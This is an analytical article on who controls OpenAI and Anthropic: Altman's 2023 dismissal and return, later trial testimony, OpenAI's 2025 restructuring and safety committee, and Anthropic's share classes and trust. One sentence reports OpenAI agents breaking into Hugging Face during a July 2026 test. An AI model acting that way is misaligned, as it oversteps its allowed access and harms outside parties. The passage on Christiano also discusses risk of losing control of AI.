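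She became more specific on a podcast in May 2024. For years, she said, Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported her most striking example, that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* goes through her claims one at a time. The main ones, with the replies to them, are these:

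| Toner's claim | Reply |
|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT | Taylor and Summers, for the new board: ChatGPT was a research project, and OpenAI had released the underlying model eight months earlier |
| Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies | OpenAI: the ownership was temporary, and he had no financial interest in the fund |
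| Altman gave directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures | Altman, under oath: he was not trying to deceive the board |
| Altman lied to other directors in an attempt to remove her | Altman: he should have handled the matter with more grace and care |

In a reply summarised by The Decoder, Taylor and Summers disputed how much the launch of ChatGPT mattered. Their objection was reasonable, since nobody at OpenAI expected it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history. But Toner's complaint was that a board cannot judge which launches matter if it learns about its company's products from social media.

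The dispute about Toner's seat began with a paper she co-wrote in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's approach to releasing models unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman objected that it damaged the company. By Toner's account, he then misled other directors to build support for removing her. If he did, that was more serious than the disagreement over the paper, because he was interfering with the only body that could dismiss him.

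The board had also received complaints from inside the company. Toner said that two executives told the directors in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman, and brought evidence (Zeff, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*). She and McCauley later wrote in *The Economist* that several senior leaders had raised "grave concerns", including a belief that Altman had created "a toxic culture of lying". BGR noted that both women still stood by the dismissal.

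Altman described the conflict very differently at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", criticised the board's handling of his removal and said there had been "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. When Musk's lawyer put other witnesses' accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it, according to *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

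### What witnesses have said under oath

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued it for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. His lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, so they asked the people behind his dismissal about it in much more detail than the old board had ever discussed it in public. They returned to the dismissal in their closing argument, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports.

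In pretrial testimony on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the supporting material had come from Murati. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, so the three empty board seats had mattered to him as well.

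News reports of Sutskever's trial testimony differ on how long he spent gathering evidence for the directors. RTÉ reported about a year, while Gold and Delouya wrote of months. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says only that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. A year of collecting evidence would suggest a planned campaign, but his earlier testimony fits Bloomberg's milder version better. Toner testified that a starting point for the board was Sutskever's decision to confide in her, according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*.

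Murati gave the most specific evidence. In recorded testimony, she said Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). She also worried that he told one person one thing and the next person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

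Murati's claim about the safety review resembles Toner's complaint about inaccurate safety information, and it concerns something Altman told Murati directly. It is also credible because she had worked for his return, so she had little reason to exaggerate the case for removing him. However, she and Sutskever have each since founded companies that compete with OpenAI. Their accounts are also not fully independent, because Sutskever relied on material from Murati.

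On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) describes the case as being about OpenAI's move away from its original form. The jury did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors, so its verdict does not settle that question.

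### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the promised investigation. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its conclusions in March 2024. According to that summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The old board had acted quickly and had not warned important partners, investigated fully or let Altman respond. 24 Канал's *Удар від своїх*, a Ukrainian article about ousted executives, reports the conclusions that the board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. Both sides have relied on these two conclusions since.

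WilmerHale's second conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it is consistent with the board having been entitled either to keep Altman or to dismiss him. A board does not need proof of misconduct to dismiss a chief executive, and directors who cannot believe what their chief executive tells them have a good reason to appoint a new one.

Outsiders cannot check how the firm reached its view. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not shared the full report inside or outside the company. The firm's clients were also directors who had taken over when Altman was already back in charge, and a finding that he had to go would have reopened the crisis. This is a reason to want the full text, though not evidence of bias. The criticism of the old board's haste is easier to accept, since Sutskever testified under oath that the directors had rushed the process because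 they were inexperienced.

### Why the directors could not make the dismissal last

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), published within weeks of the dispute, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued that even inventive governance structures struggle to restrain the profit motive. OpenAI's directors did not answer to investors, but they still depended on employees whose savings were tied to the company's value and on a supplier with its own shareholders.

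The timing of the dismissal made this worse, because it put in doubt a sale that would have let employees turn some of their pay into cash. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. In November 2023 the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of these units at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation of about $29 billion earlier that year. Units worth $300,000 at the earlier valuation would have been worth almost $900,000 at the new price.

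Money was probably not the only motive. Asked in November 2026 why so many employees had backed him, Altman said it was not about him in particular and credited a group of people who cared about the same mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). The number of signatures on the letter is also an unreliable measure of private opinion, because once most colleagues had signed, anyone who didn't risked being left behind at an empty company. Sutskever signed even though he sat on the board whose resignation the letter demanded, and Murati signed although she distrusted Altman.

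Altman's lack of shares, which was meant to keep his judgment free of financial interest, didn't help the board either, because he had none to forfeit. Many chief executives who leave on bad terms lose shares worth millions. In the same interview, Altman said that not holding any had been a mistake because it had confused people about his motives.

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board and, until the settlement, no observer. It had leverage because it had delivered only part of the at least $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI, and because OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers. In Fortune (2023), the journalist Jeremy Kahn called the structure "basically a time bomb", because OpenAI's reliance on one company for most of its cash and computing power gave that company control in practice. Microsoft also had a broad licence to OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI employees who moved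 to Microsoft could have continued much of their work.

Musk's lawyers argued that Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back. Nadella denied under oath that he had demanded Altman's return. According to ABC7 News, he said Microsoft had sought clarity from the board and tried to stabilise OpenAI, while preparing to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. Both accounts may be true. Employees who resign en masse normally lose their jobs and their projects, but Microsoft's offer to hire them largely removed that risk, so Nadella had no need to demand Altman's return.

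The directors could not have changed OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft in a weekend, but they could have prepared better. Toner has said they kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. That fear was reasonable, given what they believed about him, but secrecy kept them from sounding out Microsoft, reassuring employees about the share sale or testing whether senior managers would support the decision. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

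The directors had the memo and the executives' complaints, but they then told the staff little more than they had told the public. Some of the evidence might have exposed the people who had supplied it, and a detailed accusation could have led to a lawsuit. Still, the directors could have described one or two incidents in general terms. Instead, employees had to choose between a leader they knew and the unexplained judgment of directors most of them had never met.

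The board had no agreed successor either. Murati had shared her concerns about Altman and accepted the interim job, but within two days she was working to reverse his dismissal. According to 凤凰网科技, she said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she hadn't acted quickly. Toner testified that she thought Murati had waited to see which side would win without realising that her own choice would decide it. A firm commitment from Murati before the vote might have changed the outcome. Shear, an outsider with no following among the staff, could not have made up for the loss of her support.

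Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, went through a similar reversal in November 2026. On 12 November it announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and director. Its finance chief took over while the board looked for a successor, but Huang soon returned. Mint's column *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* described his departure as a removal and argued that Nvidia's directors had lost credibility as quickly as OpenAI's did.

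### Was the board wrong, and rightly reversed?

Many people concluded in 2023 that a clumsy board had nearly destroyed a successful company for no good reason. The journalist Kara Swisher called it "a clod of a board". The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who had defended the directors from the start, argues in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* that all the later evidence supports them. The two were largely judging different things, since a board can be right about its chief executive and still handle the dismissal badly.

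It is now hard to argue that the directors had no legitimate reason to question Altman's candour. Critics in 2023 could point out that the board had given no examples, but Toner has since described several, and Murati and Sutskever have testified to others. These accounts do not prove that Altman set out to deceive anyone, and he denies doing so.

The case against the directors is stronger on procedure. They relied heavily on Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone for a year, and on material from Murati, whom they had not asked to defend that material, and they did not hear Altman's side. An independent investigation before the vote might have produced a report that employees would accept, or shown that some of the accusations were wrong. The directors faced a real dilemma, because an investigation would also have given Altman time to organise against the board, but they skipped it even though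 it could have made their decision credible.

Critics still fault Toner for her reply when an OpenAI lawyer warned the directors that they could be in breach of their duties if the company collapsed. She said its collapse could be consistent with the mission. She later called the warning an "intimidation tactic", according to Fortune (2023). Her position was legally defensible, because the directors' duty was to a charitable purpose and not to investors' profits. But a collapse would have moved most of the researchers to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have had any say over their work. The directors therefore had good reason to settle, judged by the mission alone, once the letter had gathered most of its signatures.

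Defenders of the reversal can also argue that someone had to be able to correct the board, and that the employees provided the accountability its structure lacked. The board chose its own members, and no shareholder could vote them out. A state attorney general or a court could have intervened if the charity had broken the law, but not merely because its directors had made a poor decision.

The people who forced Altman's return were poorly placed to judge his dismissal, because they did not know what the directors knew and many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale. They forced the reversal before anyone had investigated the complaints, so his reinstatement did not establish whether he deserved to keep his job. The same pressure would probably have brought him back even if the accusations had been much worse, as long as the directors had kept them equally quiet.

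On the podcast Decoder in November 2026, Toner said that she would of course make the same decision again and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), which gives her remarks in Spanish. Asked whether Altman was trustworthy, she said that her position was clear, but that people are in trouble if their hopes for the future depend on any one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that involve more people with more perspectives. OpenAI's old board could have started by filling its three empty seats before the dispute began, although its members would first have had to agree on whom to appoint.

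## Who can hold OpenAI's leadership to account now?

OpenAI has since filled its empty seats. By the latest count, eleven people sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. Nine of them also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the AI models. Altman is chief executive of OpenAI Group and sits on both boards. Bret Taylor, who does not work for OpenAI, chairs both.

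Dismissing Altman now appears to require the votes of six of OpenAI Group's eight outside directors, whereas in 2023 it took four of the nonprofit's six directors. The Foundation could avoid that threshold by replacing OpenAI Group's directors, but mostly the same people would vote on that decision. The Foundation's power over safety is easier to use, because one of its committees can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of two states can go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms that protect this arrangement.

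### What the 2025 recapitalisation changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, pressed it to reconsider. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and the new structure took effect on 28 October.

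| Holder | Share of the equity in October 2025 | Power over OpenAI Group's directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints all of them and can remove any of them |
| Microsoft | About 27% | Can vote with other shareholders to remove some |
| Employees and other investors | About 47% | Can vote with other shareholders to remove some |

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a separate class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the Group's directors. It would keep that right even if new share sales reduced its equity to 1%.

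Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers and former OpenAI staff who opposed the restructuring. They worry that investors could use this vote against directors who put the mission first. But if every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation objects, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support a removal, so Microsoft could block it alone. If a removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

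The Foundation now also has a large financial stake in OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including about $27 billion in rights to further shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation receives "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of almost 17% a year.

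Not For Private Gain warns that this reward could lead the Foundation to favour speed over caution. But a payment that depends on the share price in 15 years gives it little reason to rush out a particular model. The Foundation's ordinary shares may create more pressure, because a 1% fall in their value costs it about $1.4 billion.

### What the attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's mission names all of humanity. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation in return for a series of commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises hers, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains Bonta's in more detail.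 These are the ones that bear most on control:

| Subject | Commitment | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | OpenAI has not published a definition of a safety decision |
| Halting releases | The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds permit it | The documents defining the committee's powers are not public |
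| Observer seat | The committee's chair can attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and receives the directors' papers | The chair has no vote there |
| Independence | Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, as must all members of its audit, pay and nominations committees | OpenAI Group's board decides who is independent |
| Overlap | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors must not sit on OpenAI Group's board | All the others may sit on both boards |
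| Notice | California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | The state must go to court if it wants to stop the change |

The rule on safety decisions in OpenAI Group's charter departs furthest from ordinary company law. Directors still balance interests on everything else, as they would at any public benefit corporation, including on lobbying, which can also affect how safely companies develop AI.

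The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. California required the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. A board resolution from September 2024 sets out the committee's authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and deploys models. Without seeing these documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could also stop a training run or a dangerous test. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so a power limited to releases would not have covered them.

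The committee has used its authority at least twice. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays to models and met no resistance (Not For Private Gain, 2026). It had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review.

The committee is less separate from OpenAI Group than its place in the Foundation suggests. Its members in September 2024 were Kolter and three people who also joined OpenAI Group's board: Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. The Foundation's board can also change the committee's authority without California's consent, though it has to tell the state about a material change in advance.

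Members of the public have to rely on the attorneys general to enforce these terms. Disputes over California's memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group executives must be available every quarter. The Foundation has to pay for experts the state hires to review transactions that require notice.

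The attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation's directors betray its mission, for example by keeping OpenAI Group directors who undermine it, but they cannot appoint a director or dismiss Altman themselves. Musk asked a judge to remove Altman from his board position, as Gold and Delouya reported. His lawsuit failed in May 2026.

### Nine people on both boards

In February 2026 seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on OpenAI Group's board, according to Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written reference site. The seven were Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. Two people joined both boards in July, and one joined only the Foundation's in September. If nobody has left either board, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve on both.

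If OpenAI Group's directors approved a release that its safety testers opposed, the Foundation could remove them. But nine of the eleven people deciding whether to do so would have taken part in the original decision, and people seldom choose to dismiss themselves. Having the same people on both boards does mean that they would know the facts, and it makes the two organisations less likely to work against each other. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission* gives avoiding fragmented governance as the reason for the overlap.

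Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's control would be "effectively meaningless" if the directors who serve on both boards were loyal mainly to OpenAI Group, and that the Foundation's power to appoint directors would then mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. The shared directors must take annual training on their separate duties, but OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer helps to provide it.

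The July appointments increased the overlap. David Vélez founded and runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince is both chairman and chief executive of the US bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted their arrival as preparation for selling shares to the public. Neither man works for OpenAI, but each runs a business with an interest in its products, and OpenAI's website profiles both banks as customers. OpenAI Group's board decides whether such a relationship could compromise a director's judgment and has not published the standard it uses.

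In September, Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. He is an AI safety researcher who led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions before leaving in 2021. As an observer, he can hear the Group board's discussions without having to defend its decisions as his own.

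In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and stressed that these figures were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he listed slowing development among the things developers could do. He added that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

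Christiano's appointment gave the Foundation the second separate director that Delaware required by late October 2026, without reducing the number who also sit on OpenAI Group's board. California's wording is slightly different, calling for one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano qualifies if "current" means anyone in office at the deadline. If it means someone who was already a director in October 2025, one of the existing directors would have had to leave OpenAI Group's board.

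### How the directors could dismiss Altman

Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to support dismissing the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The newsletter reported an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. Musk's side had an interest in making Altman look entrenched, but the number of votes needed is a factual question about the bylaws.

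| Step | November 2023 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the meeting | The other directors met without the chair, who worked under Altman | The chair does not work for OpenAI |
| Voting to dismiss | Four of the nonprofit's six directors | Six of OpenAI Group's eight outside directors |
| If that vote fails | No other body could dismiss him | The Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors and they can vote again |
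| Removing him as a director | A majority of the nonprofit's board | The Foundation can remove him from OpenAI Group's board, and its own bylaws govern his seat there |
| Making the decision last | Staff and Microsoft could force a reversal | They probably still could |

The process would now start with Taylor, who can put Altman's performance on the agenda and have the board discuss it without him. The other directors excluded Greg Brockman in 2023 but would not have to exclude Taylor. However, anyone who wants to remove Altman would first have to persuade Taylor or organise without him, and Taylor has worked closely with Altman since the day Altman returned.

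OpenAI Group's board would then vote. Altman is the only employee on it, so the votes of the other eight directors count. Removing him takes six of those votes, so three directors can block it. Before Vélez and Vince joined, there were six outside directors, and four votes would have been enough to remove him. Kolter and Christiano cannot vote at this stage, although they may know more about a safety problem than anyone who can.

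If only four of OpenAI Group's eight outside directors voted to dismiss Altman, the vote would fall short, but those four could turn to the Foundation. If Kolter and Christiano joined them, they would have six of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. They could then remove the other four outside directors from OpenAI Group's board, and the four who remained could dismiss Altman.

This works only if the Foundation can remove those directors by a simple majority, which is the usual rule in Delaware. The nonprofit's 2016 bylaws also let a majority add or remove its own board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, but its current rules may be stricter. Removing the directors would also be an extreme step, because four directors would be removing four colleagues from one board while still serving with them on the other.

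Even a valid dismissal would face the pressures that reversed the last one, because OpenAI still depends heavily on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. Requiring six votes might help a little, because employees would find it harder to reject the decision as the work of a small faction. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal and thought the board was putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors.

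### Weaker or stronger than before?

Critics have the stronger case when they argue that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has lost formal power. It could once put the mission above profit in any decision. The mission now comes first only in safety and security decisions, and on other matters the Foundation acts mainly by choosing directors. It also gave up its right to decide what happens to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Microsoft's licence used to exclude such systems, so the nonprofit could have chosen not to commercialise them.

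The Foundation may also lack the staff to use the powers it kept. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee OpenAI Group, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Taylor testified at Musk's trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may not describe how he sees the Foundation's powers. Without staff of their own, the Foundation's directors depend on the company for information. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says they largely defer to Altman.

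OpenAI, by contrast, claims in *Built to benefit everyone* that the recapitalisation maintains "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The company points out that the Foundation still controls the business and that both organisations have the same mission. It also argues that the Foundation's stake is an advantage, because commercial success gives the nonprofit more to spend on that mission.

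The comparison with 2023 supports OpenAI's case more than its critics tend to allow. The old board had almost unlimited legal power but could not make its most important decision last. A committee can delay a model with much less disruption, because no one loses a job, employees do not have to choose between leaders, and the directors do not need to find a successor. Kolter's two delays suggest that this narrower power can work, although neither he nor OpenAI has said how long they lasted or what OpenAI lost as a result. Those details matter because delaying a minor model by a week would be a much easier test of the committee's power than cancelling the year's main product.

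Control over releases therefore seems more usable than it was in 2023, and it is now backed by agreements that a state can go to court to enforce. Altman's position also seems safer. Critics are right that the Foundation's powers depend too much on people who also run the company, and two separate directors out of eleven make little difference unless the others are closely divided.

### What a stock market listing would change

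OpenAI sent the SEC a confidential draft of its listing documents in June 2026 but said it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Altman has suggested that a listing is unlikely before 2027, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. OpenAI has not published the voting structure it plans for the listed company.

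Under the current terms, people who bought shares would have no say in appointing directors. As long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to create most new shares that vote in board elections, or to change the charter in ways that particularly harm the Foundation's rights. The exceptions include issuing shares of the existing Class B in an acquisition.

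If the Foundation kept the sole right to elect directors, OpenAI would almost certainly count as a controlled company. Its commitments to California would still require a majority of independent directors and fully independent committees. OpenAI would also have to report a director's resignation over its policies, which could give a single dissenting director more influence than now.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing. The agreement with California does not guarantee the Foundation permanent control, because the Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares. Nine of that board's eleven members are currently also directors of the company that would seek the listing.

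## How is control divided at Anthropic?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. No trustee sits on the board, whereas at OpenAI mostly the same people sit on the nonprofit's board and on the company board it supervises. Anthropic's seven co-founders control the election of the other three directors through a single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most questions that go to shareholders. Anthropic created that share for its stock market listing on 19 November 2026, so the investors who bought about $81 billion of stock in the offering cannot outvote the founders on those questions.

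Under Delaware's usual rule, the trust's four directors could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, without any founder's support. The dismissal might not last, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The chair is Amodei's sister and the company's president, so she is not an independent check on him.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares on its cover. In this table, the "general vote" is the vote on everything shareholders decide together, including the three board seats that the trust does not fill.

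| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
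| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic's Class N shares keep its largest outside owners from voting, whereas OpenAI's give the Foundation control of the board. After the public offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the offering. If one of them sells to an unrelated buyer, the shares sold become Class A and gain votes. This dilutes other Class A shareholders' votes but leaves the founders' 50.1% unchanged.

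The founders' Class F share gets 50.1 votes for every 49.9 that the Class A shares have, so new voting stock cannot dilute it as it would ordinary ten-vote shares. Before the listing, the founders had no extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each of the seven founders, or about 1.70 billion in all, counting some options and other awards. A charitable fund that Anthropic set up received 846.8 million non-voting shares. Those amount to about 5% of the equity, so there must be roughly 17 billion shares in total. The founders therefore own about 10% of the equity. Because at least a third of all shares are Class N, the founders hold about 15% of Class A, and that stake carries about 7% of the general vote. If all seven voted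 the same way, they would have about 57% of the general vote.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would leave the founders with about 2% of the company in total, and the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use this share, and any four of them can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei therefore needs the votes of three other founders, or two more if his sister votes with him. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, has no vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, but these cannot add much, because his total is within 2% of every other founder's.

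If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Public investors could therefore decide a question that deadlocked the founders. The seven founders cannot tie if they all vote yes or no, so a deadlock would require an abstention, a departure or one of the decisions that need more than a simple majority.

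### Who elects each director

In spring 2026 the board had the seven members listed below. At least five of them were still on it when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October.

| Director | Background | Who fills the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | General vote |
| Daniela Amodei | President, chair and co-founder | General vote |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | General vote (at first, investors) |
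| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | Trust |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official under Donald Trump | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Trust |

The trust elected Kreps in 2024 and Hastings in 2025. Its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined, so Liddell must also hold one of the trust's four seats.

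Zinner, working from the final prospectus, confirms that the trust elects four of the seven directors but adds that one of those four seats needs a further approval. The trust has a majority of only one, so if the seat needing approval fell vacant and nobody approved a successor, the board would have three directors elected by the trust and three others, and a 3–3 vote to dismiss the chief executive would fail. How much this weakens the trust depends on who gives the approval. If the founders do, they could keep the trust from regaining its majority.

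### A chair who is the chief executive's sister

Anthropic separates the roles of chair and chief executive, but its chair, Daniela Amodei, would not be considered independent by the usual standards. She works for the company and her brother is its chief executive, and either fact would disqualify her under Nasdaq's rules. OpenAI's chair in 2023, Greg Brockman, also worked for the company.

Separating the roles still has some benefit. Dario Amodei does not set the board's agenda, and his sister does not depend on him for her standing. As a co-founder, she has the same vote as he does on how to use the Class F share. She also knows the business well enough to notice omissions in reports to the board. But as chair, she would preside over any discussion of whether to dismiss her brother, and the directors would probably be judging some of her work at the same time.

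The independent directors therefore rely heavily on Hastings, whom KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names as lead independent director. If he can call a meeting without the Amodeis and get reports directly from the safety staff, he has the kind of powers that mattered in Chen and Ma's study. If he only leads the sessions that executives don't attend, he will mostly hear what the Amodeis choose to tell the board.

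Daniela Amodei also sits on the nominating and governance committee. She can do so because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, which is exempt from the rule that this committee's members be independent. The trust's power is meant to keep managers in check, but the exemption lets a manager help choose candidates for the board. The harm is limited, because the trust decides who gets its four seats and the founders could elect their own candidates to the other three without the committee's support. The audit and pay committees are fully independent.

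The board also has a safety and risk committee, which consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell at the time of the filing. Narasimhan has relevant experience with drug trials and regulators, but neither man is an AI researcher, unlike Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's equivalent committee.

### Dismissing the chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It can only elect directors who are willing to. With all seven directors present, a dismissal would normally take four votes, so the trust's four directors could dismiss him if they all agreed. If one of them voted with the Amodeis, the others would need the vote of Razavi, or whoever holds her seat. If both Amodeis were absent, a dismissal would take three of the remaining five votes. Anthropic's bylaws could set a higher threshold, as OpenAI's do.

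If the board dismissed the chief executive, he would probably remain a director, because his seat depends on the general vote, in which the founders have a majority. The directors who had dismissed him would then have to keep meeting with him.

In November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at the company. He said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. His answer was more convincing then, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust could not yet elect a majority of the board. Four directors who own little of the company can now dismiss its founder, as OpenAI's directors did at the start of its crisis.

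A dismissal would meet some of the same resistance. The seven founders worked together at OpenAI, left within months of each other and have all stayed at Anthropic. If the other six opposed the board's decision, much of the research leadership might leave with Amodei. They could also remove Razavi and elect another ally, though that would not give them a majority on the board.

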